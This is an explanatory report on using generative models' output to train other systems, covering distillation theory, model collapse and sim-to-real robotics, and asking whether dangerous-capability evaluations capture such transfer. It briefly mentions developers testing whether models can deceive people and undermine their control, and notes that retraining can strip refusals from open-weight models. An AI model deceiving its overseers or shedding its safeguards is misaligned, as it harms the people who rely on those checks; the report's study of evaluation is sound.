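# Training Data from Generative Models, the Abilities It Passes On, and Whether Misuse Evaluations Count Them

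## How one model's output becomes another system's training data, and what misuse tests measure

A generative model is an AI model that learns patterns from existing text, images or other material and produces new material of the same kind. Most of its output goes to whoever asked for it, but some is used to train other systems. A company that wants a small chatbot to do arithmetic can have a large language model write thousands of worked solutions, then train the chatbot on them. A laboratory that wants a robot to fold towels can train it on clips of a robot folding towels, produced by a video model. Once trained, the chatbot and the robot work without the models that produced their training data.

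Developers of the most capable general-purpose models test them for abilities that could help someone cause severe harm, such as hacking or work on biological weapons. Do those tests count any abilities that a model can pass to another system through training data?

### A robot arm, a cup and a bin

Suppose a neural network controls a robot arm on a kitchen counter that must learn to put a paper cup in a bin. The network's inputs are camera images and joint positions, and its outputs are motor commands. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), an assessment by more than 100 experts, describes training as repeatedly adjusting a network's weights, the numbers inside it, on the basis of examples, which are called training data. One example might be a recording of a person steering the arm by remote control, which pairs what the camera showed at each moment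 with what the operator made the arm do. After enough adjustments, the network's commands come close to the operator's in similar scenes. Roboticists call the resulting controller a policy.

Developers often start with a model that has already learned something broader and fine-tune it, which means training it further on additional data to suit a particular task. For the arm, they could start with a vision-language-action model, which turns images and a written instruction into motor commands, and fine-tune it on a few dozen cup recordings.

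Those recordings take an operator's time to make, and they cover only what the operator happened to do. *Exploring Synthetic Data for Artificial Intelligence and Autonomous Systems* (Deng, 2023), a primer from the United Nations Institute for Disarmament Research, gives the example of a drone that flies at high altitude and so collects only pictures taken from steep angles. Those pictures may be of little use for training a drone that flies low. Similarly, recordings of a robot arm that all come from one counter and one brand of cup may be of little use for training it to work with others.

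Deng defines synthetic data as data that a computer creates artificially, in contrast to data from real events. It often imitates an existing dataset, but it doesn't have to. For example, someone who knows the physics of dice can compute how loaded dice would fall without throwing any. The older methods use rules or simulators that people write by hand. *Developing AI Agents with Simulated Data* (2026), a textbook chapter, calls the output of a simulator run a simulation trace, and this trace serves as training data. The chapter cites work that used CARLA, a driving simulator, to make pictures of fire hydrants and crosswalks, which are scarce in ordinary datasets. Labeling the pictures took no extra work because a program that places a hydrant in a scene also contains its position.

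Deng's last family of methods consists of models that learn the statistical pattern of real data and then produce new samples from it. In this report, "generated data" means synthetic data that comes from a learned model rather than from hand-written rules. The general-purpose model that produces it is the "generator", and the narrower system that trains on it, such as the arm's controller, is the "downstream system". (Elsewhere, "downstream" often refers to a product with a general-purpose model running inside it, which the arm doesn't need.) "Capability transfer" is the part of the downstream system's ability that is due to the generator's output.

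### Three ways a generator supplies the data

The textbook *Agentic Large Language Models* (van Duijn, van der Meer and colleagues, 2026) describes the process as a loop in which a generator produces data, a filter discards the poor part, and a student model trains on the rest. The generator's output varies a good deal from case to case.

The plainest product is text. *Towards Resource-Efficient LLMs* (2026), a study of the energy cost of such training, sets out the usual procedure. The researchers keep the questions in an existing dataset (mathematics problems, say, or programming tasks), throw away the answers, and have a large "teacher" model write new ones. They then fine-tune a smaller "student" on the pairs. With x for the question, y for the teacher's answer and θ for the student's weights, training lowers the quantity

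L(θ) = −Σₜ log p_θ(yₜ | x, y₁ … yₜ₋₁),

which means that at each point in the answer the student learns to give higher probability to the word, or piece of a word, that the teacher wrote next. The answer may be a bare result or a full solution trace with every step written out. The teacher has to write its answers only once, and any number of students can train on them. This is distillation, which van Duijn and colleagues treat as the special case of synthetic data in which the aim is to carry over the ability of a stronger model.

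Model-generated text can also help train robots. In *Hi Robot*, Shi, Ichter and colleagues (2025) worked on robots that clear tables, sorting paper cups as trash and reusable plastic cups as dishes. Human operators first steered the robots through the work, and the researchers cut the recordings into skills of one to three seconds, each with a short label. They then gave a large vision-language model the camera images and the label, and asked it what a user might have said to prompt that action. For "pick up the lettuce" it might write "Can you add some lettuce for me?" A smaller model then trained on the reverse task, predicting the skill from the image and the request, which the larger model had not done when generating the data. The motor control came from the human recordings.

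A generator can also produce images or video. Correctly labelled pictures of cups may be enough for a system that only has to recognise cups. The arm also needs motions, and a video contains no motor commands. Jang, Ye and colleagues (2025) worked around this in *DREAMGEN*, a project led by NVIDIA. They first fine-tuned a video model on recordings of the robot they meant to train, so that its clips would respect how that robot can move. They then gave the model a photograph of a starting scene and a written instruction, such as "Put cup in trash", and it produced a clip of the robot carrying the instruction out. A separate network compared frames of the clip and estimated which movements would lead from one to the next. Finally, they trained the robot's policy on the clips together with these estimated movements. Video models that predict how a scene will change in response to an action or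 an instruction are called world models. Here the world model supplies training data, and the robot does not use it while moving.

The third product is a program. In *AnyTask*, Gong, Zhang and colleagues (2025) gave a language model a general type of task, such as picking up and placing objects, and a description of the robot and its workspace. The language model proposed specific tasks with objects from a database and wrote the code to run them in a physics simulator. It first wrote the test for success, such as whether the cup is in the bin, and then wrote matching code to shuffle the objects between attempts, describe the scene, score partial progress and perform a scripted demonstration. The simulator ran many attempts in parallel. The pipeline kept the successful ones and replayed them with virtual cameras on, and those images and movements became the training data for a policy deployed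 on a physical arm. *Foundation Model Driven Robotics* (2025), a review, finds that models increasingly turn written descriptions into working simulation scripts.

Much of the knowledge in that last case comes from outside the generator. People wrote the simulator's physics and the basic commands that the generated code could call, and the success test removed the failures. Using a simulation-trained policy on a real machine is called sim-to-real transfer, and the policy has to work despite the reality gap, the difference between the simulated kitchen and the real one. The resulting drop in the arm's score is its performance gap, which has its own formal treatment. The video and text data also come partly from people, since DREAMGEN and Hi Robot both began with people steering robots. A trained arm's ability to bin cups is therefore little evidence, by itself, of how much the generator contributed.

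### What a dangerous-capability evaluation measures

A dangerous-capability evaluation tests whether a model could seriously help someone cause severe harm. This differs from testing whether the model behaves as its developer intends, because a perfectly obedient model can help a malicious user. *Frontier Capability Assessments* (2025), from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body of AI developers, lists the usual domains: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, sophisticated offensive hacking, and autonomous AI research. Some developers also test whether a model can deceive people and undermine their control of it.

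Developers that publish a safety framework usually set capability thresholds in advance. *Managing Advanced Cyber Risks in Frontier AI Frameworks* (2026) describes these as levels of ability that trigger more scrutiny, more safeguards or both. A typical threshold is the ability to help people with basic technical training make and use a weapon of mass destruction. In *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, the evaluator METR counted nine company policies that contain such thresholds.

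The forum distinguishes three methods of assessment, which a harmless example can illustrate. Suppose the outcome to prevent is a robot arm putting cups in a bin, and the threshold is enabling a person with no robotics training to make that happen. A relative assessment compares the new model's score on a robotics exam with that of an older model already judged safe. If experts believe that novices always get stuck on writing the control code, a bottleneck assessment tests whether the model can write it. A threat simulation gives novices an arm and some time, lets half of them use the model, and counts the cups in each group's bin.

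The difference between the two groups is the uplift, meaning how much more people can do with the model than with the best alternative. Vaccaro, Song and colleagues (2026) argue that safety research relies too heavily on fixed question sets and should make uplift a core measure. Their baseline is what people can already do with conventional tools. Researchers also use other baselines. Bengio and colleagues describe uplift studies that compare people who have a model with people who have, for instance, only the internet. Their related term "marginal risk" covers only the risk a release adds beyond that of existing models and technologies. A model can show a large uplift over a search engine and still add almost nothing to what people could do with a free model released a year earlier.

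Uplift also depends on what the user already has. In *Substantive Frontier Model Evaluation for Beginners* (CSIS, 2026), Carter Musheno of the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank, pictures each actor on a ladder below a gate. The rungs already in place are the actor's money, expertise, equipment and staff, and AI can add some of the missing ones. For example, a workshop with ten robotic arms may gain a great deal from advice on motor control that would be of little use to a person without one.

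Testers also have to decide which version of the model to examine. Released models usually have safeguards, such as training to refuse harmful requests. A low score can result from either refusal or a lack of ability, and the forum asks testers in its report to distinguish the two. Testing without safeguards estimates what the model can do, while testing with them estimates what a user can get out of the released product. The estimate without safeguards matters more for an open-weight model, whose parameters anyone can download, because retraining can remove the refusals.

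### What a test of the generator may miss

A model-level evaluation tests a model's own answers and actions, not what others build with its output. A test of arm control produces no result for the video model that made the cup clips, because that model can't output motor commands. The test therefore doesn't measure whether the policy trained on those clips can bin cups reliably.

In other cases the test could reveal a good deal. When a student model learns by copying a teacher model's written solutions, anyone who grades those solutions has already seen the training material. A threat simulation might even test the training route directly if the participants have the time, hardware and permission to train a model, but not if they have only an afternoon and a chat window.

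The question is whether the tests developers run on a generator's own answers and actions show what a system trained on its output can do, when that system could cause serious harm. Answering it requires three things.

One thing to measure is how much ability transfers to the downstream system. *Adaptation of Foundation Models in Medical Image Analysis* (2026), a review from a field that uses many synthetic images, rightly judges samples by whether they improve performance on real data, not by whether they look realistic. A fair experiment starts both versions of the downstream system from the same model and changes only the training data. Suppose a robot arm puts a cup in the bin in four attempts out of ten after training on human recordings, and in seven after the generator's clips are added. The transfer is three in ten. If a hand-built simulator would have brought the arm to six, the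 uplift is only one in ten, and a policymaker who hears only the transfer figure may worry too much.

It is also unclear whether anyone uses the method for harm. A laboratory result shows that something is possible, but the misuse may never happen, because an easier way exists or because the people who want the result lack other things they need to achieve it. A lack of reported misuse is only weak evidence that none occurs, since someone who runs an open-weight generator on their own computers sends no requests for its developer to notice.

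Published reports of misuse evaluations can show whether testers had the model produce training data, trained a second system on it and measured the result, or at least considered this possibility when judging the risk. A developer may have run such a test without publishing it, so the absence of a published test doesn't prove that none was run.

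## What theory says a system can learn from generated data

Training on a teacher's answers pushes a student model toward giving the same answers. It often makes the student more capable too, but the standard mathematics of distillation describes only the first effect. Closely matching the teacher is neither necessary nor sufficient for the student to perform well.

### Matching a teacher's answers

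Hinton, Vinyals and Dean set out the usual form of the method in *Distilling the Knowledge in a Neural Network* (2015). Their teachers were classifiers, networks that give a probability to every possible label. Suppose a teacher labels a photograph 90% "cup", 9% "bowl" and 1% "shoe". A student that trains on the correct label alone learns that the object is a cup. If it trains on all three probabilities, called soft targets, it also learns that this cup looks more like a bowl than a shoe.

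Very small probabilities have almost no effect on training, so the method first flattens the distribution. A network computes a score zᵢ for each label i and converts the scores to probabilities:

qᵢ = exp(zᵢ/τ) / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ/τ).

The temperature τ is normally 1. Setting it to 2 changes the teacher's probabilities from 90, 9 and 1 percent to about 70, 22 and 7 percent. The student trains at the higher temperature and returns to 1 afterwards.

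With p for the teacher's distribution and q for the student's, the distillation objective is to make

KL(p‖q) = Σᵢ pᵢ log(pᵢ/qᵢ)

as small as possible. This quantity, the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, is zero when the two distributions are identical. It grows when the student gives a low probability to something that is likely under the teacher. A student that trains on a language model's text usually sees only the words and not the probabilities behind them. That makes less difference than one might expect. Averaged over many sampled answers, the usual loss for training on text equals this same divergence plus a constant that the student can't affect. Stored text can therefore lead to the same result, although each example carries less information and the student needs more of them.

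Hinton and colleagues tried the method on handwritten digits. The large network made 67 errors on the test set, a smaller one trained in the ordinary way made 146, and the smaller one trained on soft targets made 74. They then removed every 3 from the student's training examples. The student misread 133 of the 1,010 threes in the test set, mostly because it had learned that "3" was never the answer. After they raised a single number, the student's bias toward answering "3", it read 98.6% of them correctly. They chose that adjustment using the test results, so the figure is somewhat optimistic. Still, the student had learned most of what a 3 looks like from the small probabilities that the teacher gave to "3" on pictures of other digits. A student can therefore learn about a subject that has been removed from its training examples, at least when it is trained on the teacher's probabilities.

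### Why matching is not the same as ability

*Does Knowledge Distillation Really Work?* (2021) separates fidelity (how closely a student's predictions match its teacher's) from generalization (how well the student does on new data). Student image classifiers often made very different predictions from their teachers, even when they had the capacity to match them exactly. When the student had the same design as the teacher, the mismatch went along with better accuracy. In language models, *On the Generalization vs Fidelity Paradox in Knowledge Distillation* (2025) found only a weak, statistically insignificant correlation between how closely a student agreed with its teacher and how well the student performed.

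The opposite failure also occurs. The divergence above is the student's average surprise at the teacher's choices minus the teacher's own uncertainty, so it can be tiny even when both are large. *On-Policy or Off-Policy Learning?* (2026) describes a small language model that trained on its own attempts while a teacher supplied probabilities for each next word. Early in training the match looked very good, but both models were spreading their probability almost evenly over the equivalent of about 163,000 choices, so the text was close to random.

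Some students are also too small to represent everything the teacher does. Liu, Wei and Zimmert analyze this case in *Reverse-KL Policy Distillation* (2026). Their guarantees have the form

student's divergence ≤ A × (divergence of the best possible student) + B × log(K/δ)/N,

where K is the number of students the method can choose among, N is the number of training episodes, δ is the accepted chance that the guarantee fails, and A and B depend on the setting. More data shrinks the second term toward zero. It does nothing for the first, which reflects what the student's design can represent.

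When a student can't copy everything its teacher does, the training objective affects what it leaves out. Suppose a teacher controlling a robot arm reaches for a cup from the left half the time and from the right half the time, and the student can learn only one approach. The forward divergence above is then infinite, because the student gives zero probability to something the teacher does. The reverse divergence, KL(q‖p), is log 2, or about 0.69, because the teacher uses the student's approach half the time. Learning one approach is probably better for an arm, since a compromise between left and right might drive the gripper straight into the cup.

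Tang and Yang tested what each direction of the divergence passes on in *On-Policy Distillation Teaches New Skills but Not New Knowledge* (2026). The facts were tables of random digits, which a model can only memorize because no rule connects the entries. The skill was combining lookups in a branching order, when the student had previously learned only to do them one after another. Some teachers had been trained on extra tables and others on branching. The students produced their own attempts and trained on the teacher's probabilities with the reverse divergence. Students whose teacher had the branching skill averaged 79% on branching patterns that neither model had trained on, against less than 1% for students whose teacher lacked it. Students whose teacher had the extra tables averaged 13% on single lookups in those tables. Switching to the forward divergence restored much of the missing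 factual transfer.

The direction of the divergence may also affect whether students learn a teacher's mistakes. In a test on one pair of models, *ErrOPD* (2026) found one of the teacher's errors in 497 samples from students trained with the forward divergence, and in none of 2,424 samples from students trained with the reverse divergence. Ordinary training on a teacher's stored text uses the forward divergence, so it may well pass on mistakes along with facts.

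### How much of the gap closes

A common summary of transfer is the share of the performance gap recovered:

share = (student after − student before) / (teacher − student before).

If the student scores 20 before training and 50 after it, and the teacher scores 80, the share is (50 − 20)/(80 − 20) = 30/60, or one half. A share of 1 means the student now matches the teacher's score. A negative share means training lowered the student's score, and a share above 1 means the student now scores higher than the teacher.

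The share of the gap that distillation closes should always be reported with the raw scores. In a speech-recognition experiment by Hinton and colleagues, the ordinary model labeled 58.9% of sound frames correctly, a group of ten models 61.1%, and a single model distilled from the group 60.8%. The distilled model closed 86% of the gap between the ordinary model and the group, but gained only 1.9 percentage points.

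The formula adapts one from 2023. *Selective Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2025) explains that Burns and colleagues introduced the original for cases where a weak model labels the training data for a stronger one. Its scale runs from the weak model's score to the score the strong model achieves with correct labels. *Improving Weak-to-Strong Generalization with Reliability-Aware Alignment* (2024) points out that the measure is invalid if the weak model scores above the top of that scale. It is also invalid here if the student starts out better than the teacher.

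Calculating the share also requires a teacher that can take the test, which the video model behind the cup clips can't. A researcher could instead set the top of the scale to another score, such as the same arm's score after training on plenty of real recordings. The share would then measure how well generated clips replace real ones, which is useful but no longer compares the arm with the generator.

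### From a simulated kitchen to a real one

A student of arithmetic trains and works on the same kind of question. A robot that learns from simulated or generated experience has to work somewhere else, and Aljalbout, Xing and colleagues (2026), in *The Reality Gap in Robotics*, give formal definitions of what can differ. They describe a task by its states s (where the arm and cup are), the robot's actions a, and observations such as camera images. T(·|s,a) is the probability of each possible next state, and O(·|s) the probability of each possible observation. D is any measure of how far apart two distributions are. The reality gap then consists mainly of a dynamics gap and a perception gap:

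G_dyn = E[ D( T_sim(·|s,a) ‖ T_real(·|s,a) ) ]

G_perc = E[ D( O_sim(·|s) ‖ O_real(·|s) ) ].

E is the average over situations that arise in the real environment. The dynamics gap is large if, for example, the simulator treats a paper cup as rigid but the real cup crumples in the gripper. The perception gap is large if the simulated camera leaves out the glare from the kitchen window.

The performance gap belongs to a particular policy π:

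G_perf = | J_sim(π) − J_real(π) |,

where J is the total reward the policy can expect, with later rewards counting for less. If the arm gets one point for each cup in the bin, makes one attempt at a time and has no discount for delay, J is its success rate. An arm that succeeds 90% of the time in simulation and 60% in reality has a performance gap of 30 points.

The performance gap between simulation and reality can mislead by itself, because a policy that always fails in both has a gap of zero. The gap has to be reported together with the policy's real-world score.

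The size of the reality gap doesn't determine the size of the performance gap. Aljalbout and colleagues write that an exact simulator is neither achievable in practice nor necessary, since a policy can be robust to the differences between simulation and reality. But a policy may also exploit a small flaw in the simulated physics and score very well in simulation by doing something that can't work in the real world. In principle, the same definitions apply to a world model, with its predictions replacing the simulator's. Measuring the gaps would usually be harder, because a video model has no explicit values for objects' weight or friction to compare with the real ones.

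The best-known theorem about training in one setting and working in another comes from Ben-David, Blitzer and colleagues (2009), in *A theory of learning from different domains*. It covers classifiers that answer yes or no, such as "is there a cup in this picture?" The classifier h trains on a source domain, here the generated pictures, and then works on a target domain, the real ones. Leaving out a term for sampling error, the bound is

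target error ≤ source error + ½d + λ.

The source error is how often h is wrong on generated pictures. The next term, ½d, measures how much the generated and real pictures differ in ways that matter to this kind of classifier. Any two classifiers that training could have produced disagree on some share of the generated pictures and some share of the real ones, and ½d is the largest possible difference between those shares across all such pairs. One can estimate ½d without labels, roughly by training another classifier to tell generated pictures from real ones. If that classifier can't tell them apart, ½d is small.

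The last term, λ, is the best joint error, meaning the lowest combined error that any single classifier can achieve on the two domains. Suppose every cup in the generated pictures is labeled "trash", but in the kitchen reusable cups count as dishes. No classifier can then be right in both places, so λ is large, and adding more pictures of the same kind won't help. Making the pictures more realistic would lower d, but the labels would still be wrong. Finding this problem requires at least some correctly labeled real pictures.

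With a source error of 3%, ½d of 10% and λ of 2%, the target error is at most 15%. The theorem gives only an upper bound, so the actual error could be much lower.

Ben-David and colleagues also give the theoretical case for co-training. If training minimizes a weighted average of the errors on real and generated data, with weight α on the real data, that average differs from the target error by at most (1 − α)(½d + λ). In the example, this limit is 12 points with generated pictures alone and 6 with equal weights. Putting all the weight on real data removes the difference, but if there are few real pictures, the classifier may fit chance features of that small sample. The best weight depends on how much data of each kind there is and how far apart the domains are.

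For a modern robot policy, the theorem is little more than a guide to what can go wrong. Its sampling term, left out above, grows with the flexibility of the classifier. If the standard measure of flexibility is one million and there are a million unlabeled pictures from each domain, the term is about 21, which is too large to limit an error rate that can't exceed 1 anyway. The theorem also assumes that the pictures are drawn independently from a fixed source, but a robot's actions partly determine what it sees next. If its arm knocks the cup over, the robot has to deal with a scene that may not appear in its training data.

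### Whether generated data can add information

There is a simple argument that generated data can't teach a system anything about the world that wasn't already in the generator's training data. The data processing inequality, a theorem of information theory, implies that no computation on a dataset can increase the information it contains about the world. A generator trained only on a thousand photographs of cups can produce a million more, but these hold no more information about real cups than the original thousand.

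The theorem is correct, but the limit it sets depends on the generator's whole training set, not the student's. A roboticist may have a few dozen recordings of one arm at one counter, while a general-purpose video model may have been trained on a vast number of clips of kitchens, hands and falling objects. The model's output can contain a great deal that is missing from the roboticist's recordings, even though all of it derives from the model's own training data. This is the main theoretical reason to expect capability transfer.

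New information can also enter through a check that doesn't depend on the generator, such as a simulator that runs the program, a proof checker, or a person who looks at the picture. Suppose a model writes 1,000 solutions and 100 are correct. An imperfect checker that accepts 90% of the correct solutions and 10% of the wrong ones keeps 90 of each, raising the share of correct solutions from 10% to 50%. If it instead accepted only 1% of the wrong ones, it would keep nine of them, and 91% of the filtered set would be correct. A student model trained on the filtered set may become more reliable than the generator.

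*Beyond Model Collapse* (2024) starts from the observation that telling good examples from bad ones is often easier than producing good ones, for both people and machines. In experiments on news summaries and on a problem in matrix algebra, models trained on unfiltered model output got worse, but filtering that output with even imperfect verifiers could prevent the decline.

A check adds information only about what it tests. A proof checker can confirm that a proof is valid but not that the theorem is worth proving, and a simulator can confirm only that a motion works in the simulator. Filtering also can't select what the generator never produces. If a model has no chance of writing a correct solution, the checker rejects everything, leaving nothing to train on.

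### Model collapse

A well-known objection to training on generated data is that doing so repeatedly makes models worse. *AI models collapse when trained on recursively generated data* (Shumailov, Shumaylov and colleagues, 2024) defines model collapse as a degenerative process in which each generation's output pollutes the training data of the next. The models first lose rare cases, then converge on a distribution that bears little resemblance to the original data, often with much less variety.

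The simplest example is a bell curve, or Gaussian. Draw 100 numbers from it, fit a new bell curve to those numbers, throw the old one away, and repeat. The usual fit takes the average of the 100 numbers as the center and the average squared distance from that center as the variance. But the 100 numbers are, on the whole, slightly closer to their own average than to the true center, so the fitted variance comes out too small. On average it is (n − 1)/n of the previous one for n samples, a factor that Turgeman and Tirer derive for the first fit in *Model Collapse Is Avoidable Even as Real Data Vanishes* (2026). With n = 100 the curve keeps 99% of its variance each round, and after 100 rounds it keeps

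0.99¹⁰⁰ ≈ 0.37,

or about 37% on average. A few lucky runs pull that average up, and in a typical run only about 13% is left. The center wanders as well, usually by something like 0.8 of the original standard deviation.

A standard correction, dividing by 99 instead of 100, removes the bias in each fit but doesn't prevent the collapse. *On the Stability of Iterative Retraining of Generative Models* (2023) shows that the average variance then stays constant while the expected standard deviation still shrinks. According to *Rate of Model Collapse in Recursive Training* (2024), the variance goes to zero in virtually every run. The average can stay constant while almost every run shrinks because a few very large values offset the rest, which is common when a quantity is repeatedly multiplied by random factors. For example, if a quantity is equally likely to grow or shrink by half at each step,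 its average doesn't change, but one step up and one step down leave it at 75% of its starting value.

Shumailov and colleagues list finite sampling as one of three causes, along with models too simple for the data and flaws in the training procedure. Finite sampling alone is enough to lose rare cases. If one clip in 500 would show a cup tipping over, a set of 100 clips has about an 82% chance of containing no such case, and a system trained on that set learns nothing about tipping cups from it.

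Collapse in this sense takes many generations. Generating one set of clips for one robot arm is a single round, and a single round reduces the bell curve's variance by 1%. The collapse results are therefore weak evidence against the kind of capability transfer relevant to misuse. They matter more for a developer that trains each new generator on the last one's output.

### Keeping real data, and filtering the rest

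The bell curve shrinks so much because each round discards all the earlier data. *Position: Model Collapse Does Not Mean What You Think* (Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues, 2025) points out that many prominent papers assume data is discarded this way, and argues that this is unrealistic for developers who train on the web, because their datasets of real and generated material keep growing. Shumailov and colleagues themselves found that when each generation of a small language model also trained on a random 10% of the original data, its performance dropped only slightly.

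Turgeman and Tirer proved how much difference this makes for the bell curve. In their version, training starts with some real samples, each round adds a new batch, and the fit uses everything collected so far without distinguishing real from generated. If the first 100 samples are real, the average variance never falls below 98% of the true value, however much generated data follows. If every later batch also contains some fixed share of new real data, even 1%, the fitted curve eventually converges to the true one. The exact condition is that the sum

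Σₜ (real share of batch t) × (batch t's share of all data so far)

grows without limit. With batches of equal size the second factor falls off like 1/t, and the sum of 1/t has no limit, so any constant real share is enough.

Turgeman and Tirer also found that the estimate of the center improves at the best possible rate as long as less than half of each batch is generated, and that beyond half it improves more and more slowly. A guarantee about infinitely many rounds is therefore of little use to a developer who trains for only a few rounds on mostly generated data.

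Researchers disagree about whether real data prevents model collapse. *A Closer Look at Model Collapse* (2025) cites one result in which collapse persists in mixtures of real and generated data, and an argument that accumulating data only delays it. Researchers disagree partly because they define collapse differently. Schaeffer and colleagues found eight definitions in 28 papers. In one experiment, an image generator's error doubled by the fifth round and then leveled off. The researchers who ran it called this collapse because the model had become worse, while another group took the same graph as evidence that collapse had not happened because the error had stopped growing. Schaeffer and colleagues think the general alarm is overblown, but they still consider the loss of rare cases a serious problem.

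Real generators also have errors that the bell curve doesn't. *Recursively Trained Diffusion Models* (2026) shows that a single approximation in how diffusion models, the kind behind many image and video generators, produce samples is enough to make them drift, even with fresh real data in every round. In an experiment in *Quantifying Error Propagation and Model Collapse in Diffusion Models* (2026), where a tenth of each round's data was real, the output became progressively more spread out, whereas the bell curve narrows. The Gaussian case is therefore not a reliable guide to the numbers for a video model, or even to the direction of the error.

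The other response to model collapse is to filter the generated data. Yi, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Escaping Model Collapse via Synthetic Data Verification*, study what happens when a model retrains repeatedly on its own output, filtered each time by an outside verifier. Their theory covers linear regression, where a model is a list of coefficients and one true list exists. Filtering makes the estimate less noisy but pulls it toward the coefficients the verifier treats as correct. Each round shrinks the remaining distance to those coefficients by a roughly constant factor. An unbiased verifier leads the model to the true coefficients. A slightly biased one produces early gains that level off and may reverse, and a strongly biased one makes the model worse than it was at the start.

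Yi and colleagues then tried this with a generator of handwritten digits that had seen only 500 real images. After 40 rounds of filtered retraining, it scored 21.2 on a standard measure of distance from real images, where lower is better. A generator trained on all 60,000 real images scored 17.6. Without the filter, quality fell badly. The best verifier had trained on the 60,000 images, so its decisions to accept or reject generated images passed some of their information to the generator. With weaker verifiers, quality plateaued earlier or declined. In another test, on news summaries, the verifier scored each summary against a correct one, which someone with a new problem wouldn't have.

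A filter can also reduce variety. The digit verifier tended to reject the shapes that were hardest to generate, so these became rarer in the next round's training data. *When Sample Selection Bias Precipitates Model Collapse* (2026) treats such biased selection as a separate cause of collapse. For a robot, the verifier is often a simulator that keeps the successful attempts. If the theory carries over, repeated rounds would pull the policy toward what works in that simulator, and every error in the simulator's physics would bias the verifier.

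## Experiments with robots trained in hand-built simulators

Roboticists trained policies in hand-built simulators long before video models could supply training data, so these simulators are the main baseline for measuring a generator's uplift. *A Survey of Robotic Navigation and Manipulation with Physics Simulators* (Wong, Kang and colleagues, 2025) describes them as having two layers. A physics engine computes how the robot and the objects around it move, and a platform built on the engine renders camera images, models the other sensors and sets up tasks. A policy can learn in the simulator from demonstrations or by reinforcement learning, in which it tries actions and training makes the rewarded ones more likely. Reinforcement learning can take an enormous number of tries, many of which would damage a real robot.

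### Why a policy that works in simulation can fail on hardware

Suppose the arm from the earlier sections has trained entirely in simulation and now reaches for its first real cup, starting from a camera image. Many simulators add random noise of a fixed size to sensor readings, but as Aljalbout and colleagues explain, real noise varies with light, motion, temperature and the surface in view. Depth cameras tend to lose data at the edges of objects, including the rim of the cup, which the arm must locate.

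When the policy then sends a command, the motor in most simulators delivers the requested force at once. Real motors lag, gears have some play, and the manufacturer's firmware may filter or limit commands in ways the robot's owner can't inspect. If the gripper approaches at half a meter per second and these effects add a 50-millisecond delay, it travels 2.5 centimeters farther than it would in the simulator, which is enough to knock the cup over.

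Next, the fingers touch the cup. Simulators usually treat objects as rigid bodies that touch at a few points, with simplified friction, because more accurate models take too long to compute. Even the simplest law of friction shows how a small error can matter. Two fingers that each press with force N can hold a cup of mass m if

2μN ≥ mg,

where μ is the coefficient of friction and g is the acceleration due to gravity. A 100-gram cup weighs about 1 newton. If μ is 0.5 in the simulator, pressing with 1.2 newtons per finger supports up to 1.2 newtons, and the cup stays put. If the real cup is a little greasy and μ is 0.3, the same grip supports only 0.72 newtons. A policy that has learned to squeeze gently, so as not to crush the paper, could succeed every time in simulation and drop every real cup.

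Small errors can also build up over an attempt. Wong and colleagues collect measurements of how much a simulator's details matter. In one comparison, switching to a different physics engine within the same simulation program cut the error in position and orientation by about two thirds. In another, a policy for assembling parts never succeeded on the real robot until the researchers added noise and interpolation to the simulated timing of its movements, after which it succeeded half the time.

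In one navigation simulator, robots that hit a wall slid along it, and the policies learned to exploit this to get around. A real robot usually stops when it hits a wall. Researchers can detect such problems by scoring several policies in both simulation and reality and computing the correlation between the scores, where 1 means that simulated scores predict real ones perfectly. Wong and colleagues report that the correlation was 0.603 with wall sliding and 0.875 after the researchers changed how the simulator handled collisions.

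### Domain randomization

One way to cope with an inaccurate simulator is to train in a great many inaccurate versions of it. In domain randomization, the simulator keeps drawing new settings from wide ranges: colors, lighting, camera position, friction, mass, delay. Ordinary training in simulation looks for the policy π with the highest expected reward J for one group of settings ξ. Domain randomization instead looks for the policy with the highest average,

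E_ξ[ J_ξ(π) ],

over all the settings the simulator might draw. If the real world resembles some of them, the policy has a good chance of working there.

In the cup example, suppose μ varies evenly between 0.2 and 0.8. The gentle grip now fails in more than a third of simulated attempts, so training favors a firmer one. About 2.5 newtons per finger would hold the cup across the whole range but might crush a thin cup. Very wide ranges can therefore make the policy too cautious or too forceful, or make the task too hard to learn.

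Tobin, Fong and colleagues (2017), in *Domain Randomization for Transferring Deep Neural Networks*, tested the idea on vision. They trained a network to locate an object on a table from a single camera image, using crude computer drawings in which the table, the objects and the robot had random colors and patterns. On 480 real photographs, the network's average error was about 1.5 centimeters, compared with 0.3 to 0.5 in simulation. Using the network's position estimates and standard motion-planning software, a robot picked up the right object from a cluttered table in 38 of 40 attempts.

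Accuracy depended heavily on the variety of the simulated training images. It fell sharply when Tobin and colleagues used fewer than 1,000 textures. When they left objects besides the target out of the training scenes, the error on real tables with such objects rose from 1.8 to 7.2 centimeters. They used real photographs only for testing, but they built some knowledge of the real setup into the simulator by fixing the table's height and placing the simulated camera roughly where the real one stood.

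*Robust Visual Sim-to-Real Transfer for Robotic Manipulation* (2023) describes a similar experiment that also compared simulated with real training data. Randomizing textures reduced the error in locating a real cube from 7.55 to 2.52 centimeters. In scenes whose appearance varied, the best network trained only in simulation was off by 1.39 centimeters, while one trained on 750 real images was off by 3.08. Simulated data can apparently work better than real data when the real data is scarce and all looks alike.

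In *Solving Rubik's Cube with a Robot Hand*, Akkaya, Andrychowicz and colleagues (2019) at OpenAI took domain randomization much further. Ordinary software worked out the sequence of moves, and a neural network controlled the five-fingered robot hand that had to make them. Training began in a single simulated environment, and the range of each setting widened as the network improved. By the end, simulated gravity varied between 6 and 14 meters per second squared (on Earth it is about 9.8). The network also had a memory, and in simulated tests it got faster during an attempt, apparently by adapting to how that version of the hand and cube behaved.

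On the real hand, the researchers gave each policy ten attempts at one fixed scramble. The best policy got at least halfway in six of its ten attempts and finished in two of those. It relied on a cube with sensors that reported the angle of each face. When it had to judge the angles from camera images, it got halfway twice and never finished. A policy trained with hand-picked ranges and far less computing power never got halfway. These figures are rough, because two successes in ten attempts are compatible with a true rate from about 3% to 56%.

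The effect of randomization is clearer in the vision network. Without randomization, the network's error in estimating the cube's orientation was about 4 degrees in simulation and 129 degrees in reality. Randomization raised the error in simulation to 6.5 degrees but reduced the error on the real cube to 7.8 degrees.

The project used some real data, although the vision network trained on no real images. Akkaya and colleagues recorded how the physical hand's joints moved and adjusted the simulated hand to move in much the same way, which improved performance significantly. A motion-capture system also tracked the fingertips during the attempts. Transfer could still be fragile. An earlier policy for turning a block had averaged 18.8 successful turns in a row, but it averaged 4 when the team reran it after changes to the hardware and the simulator.

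### Calibrating the simulator

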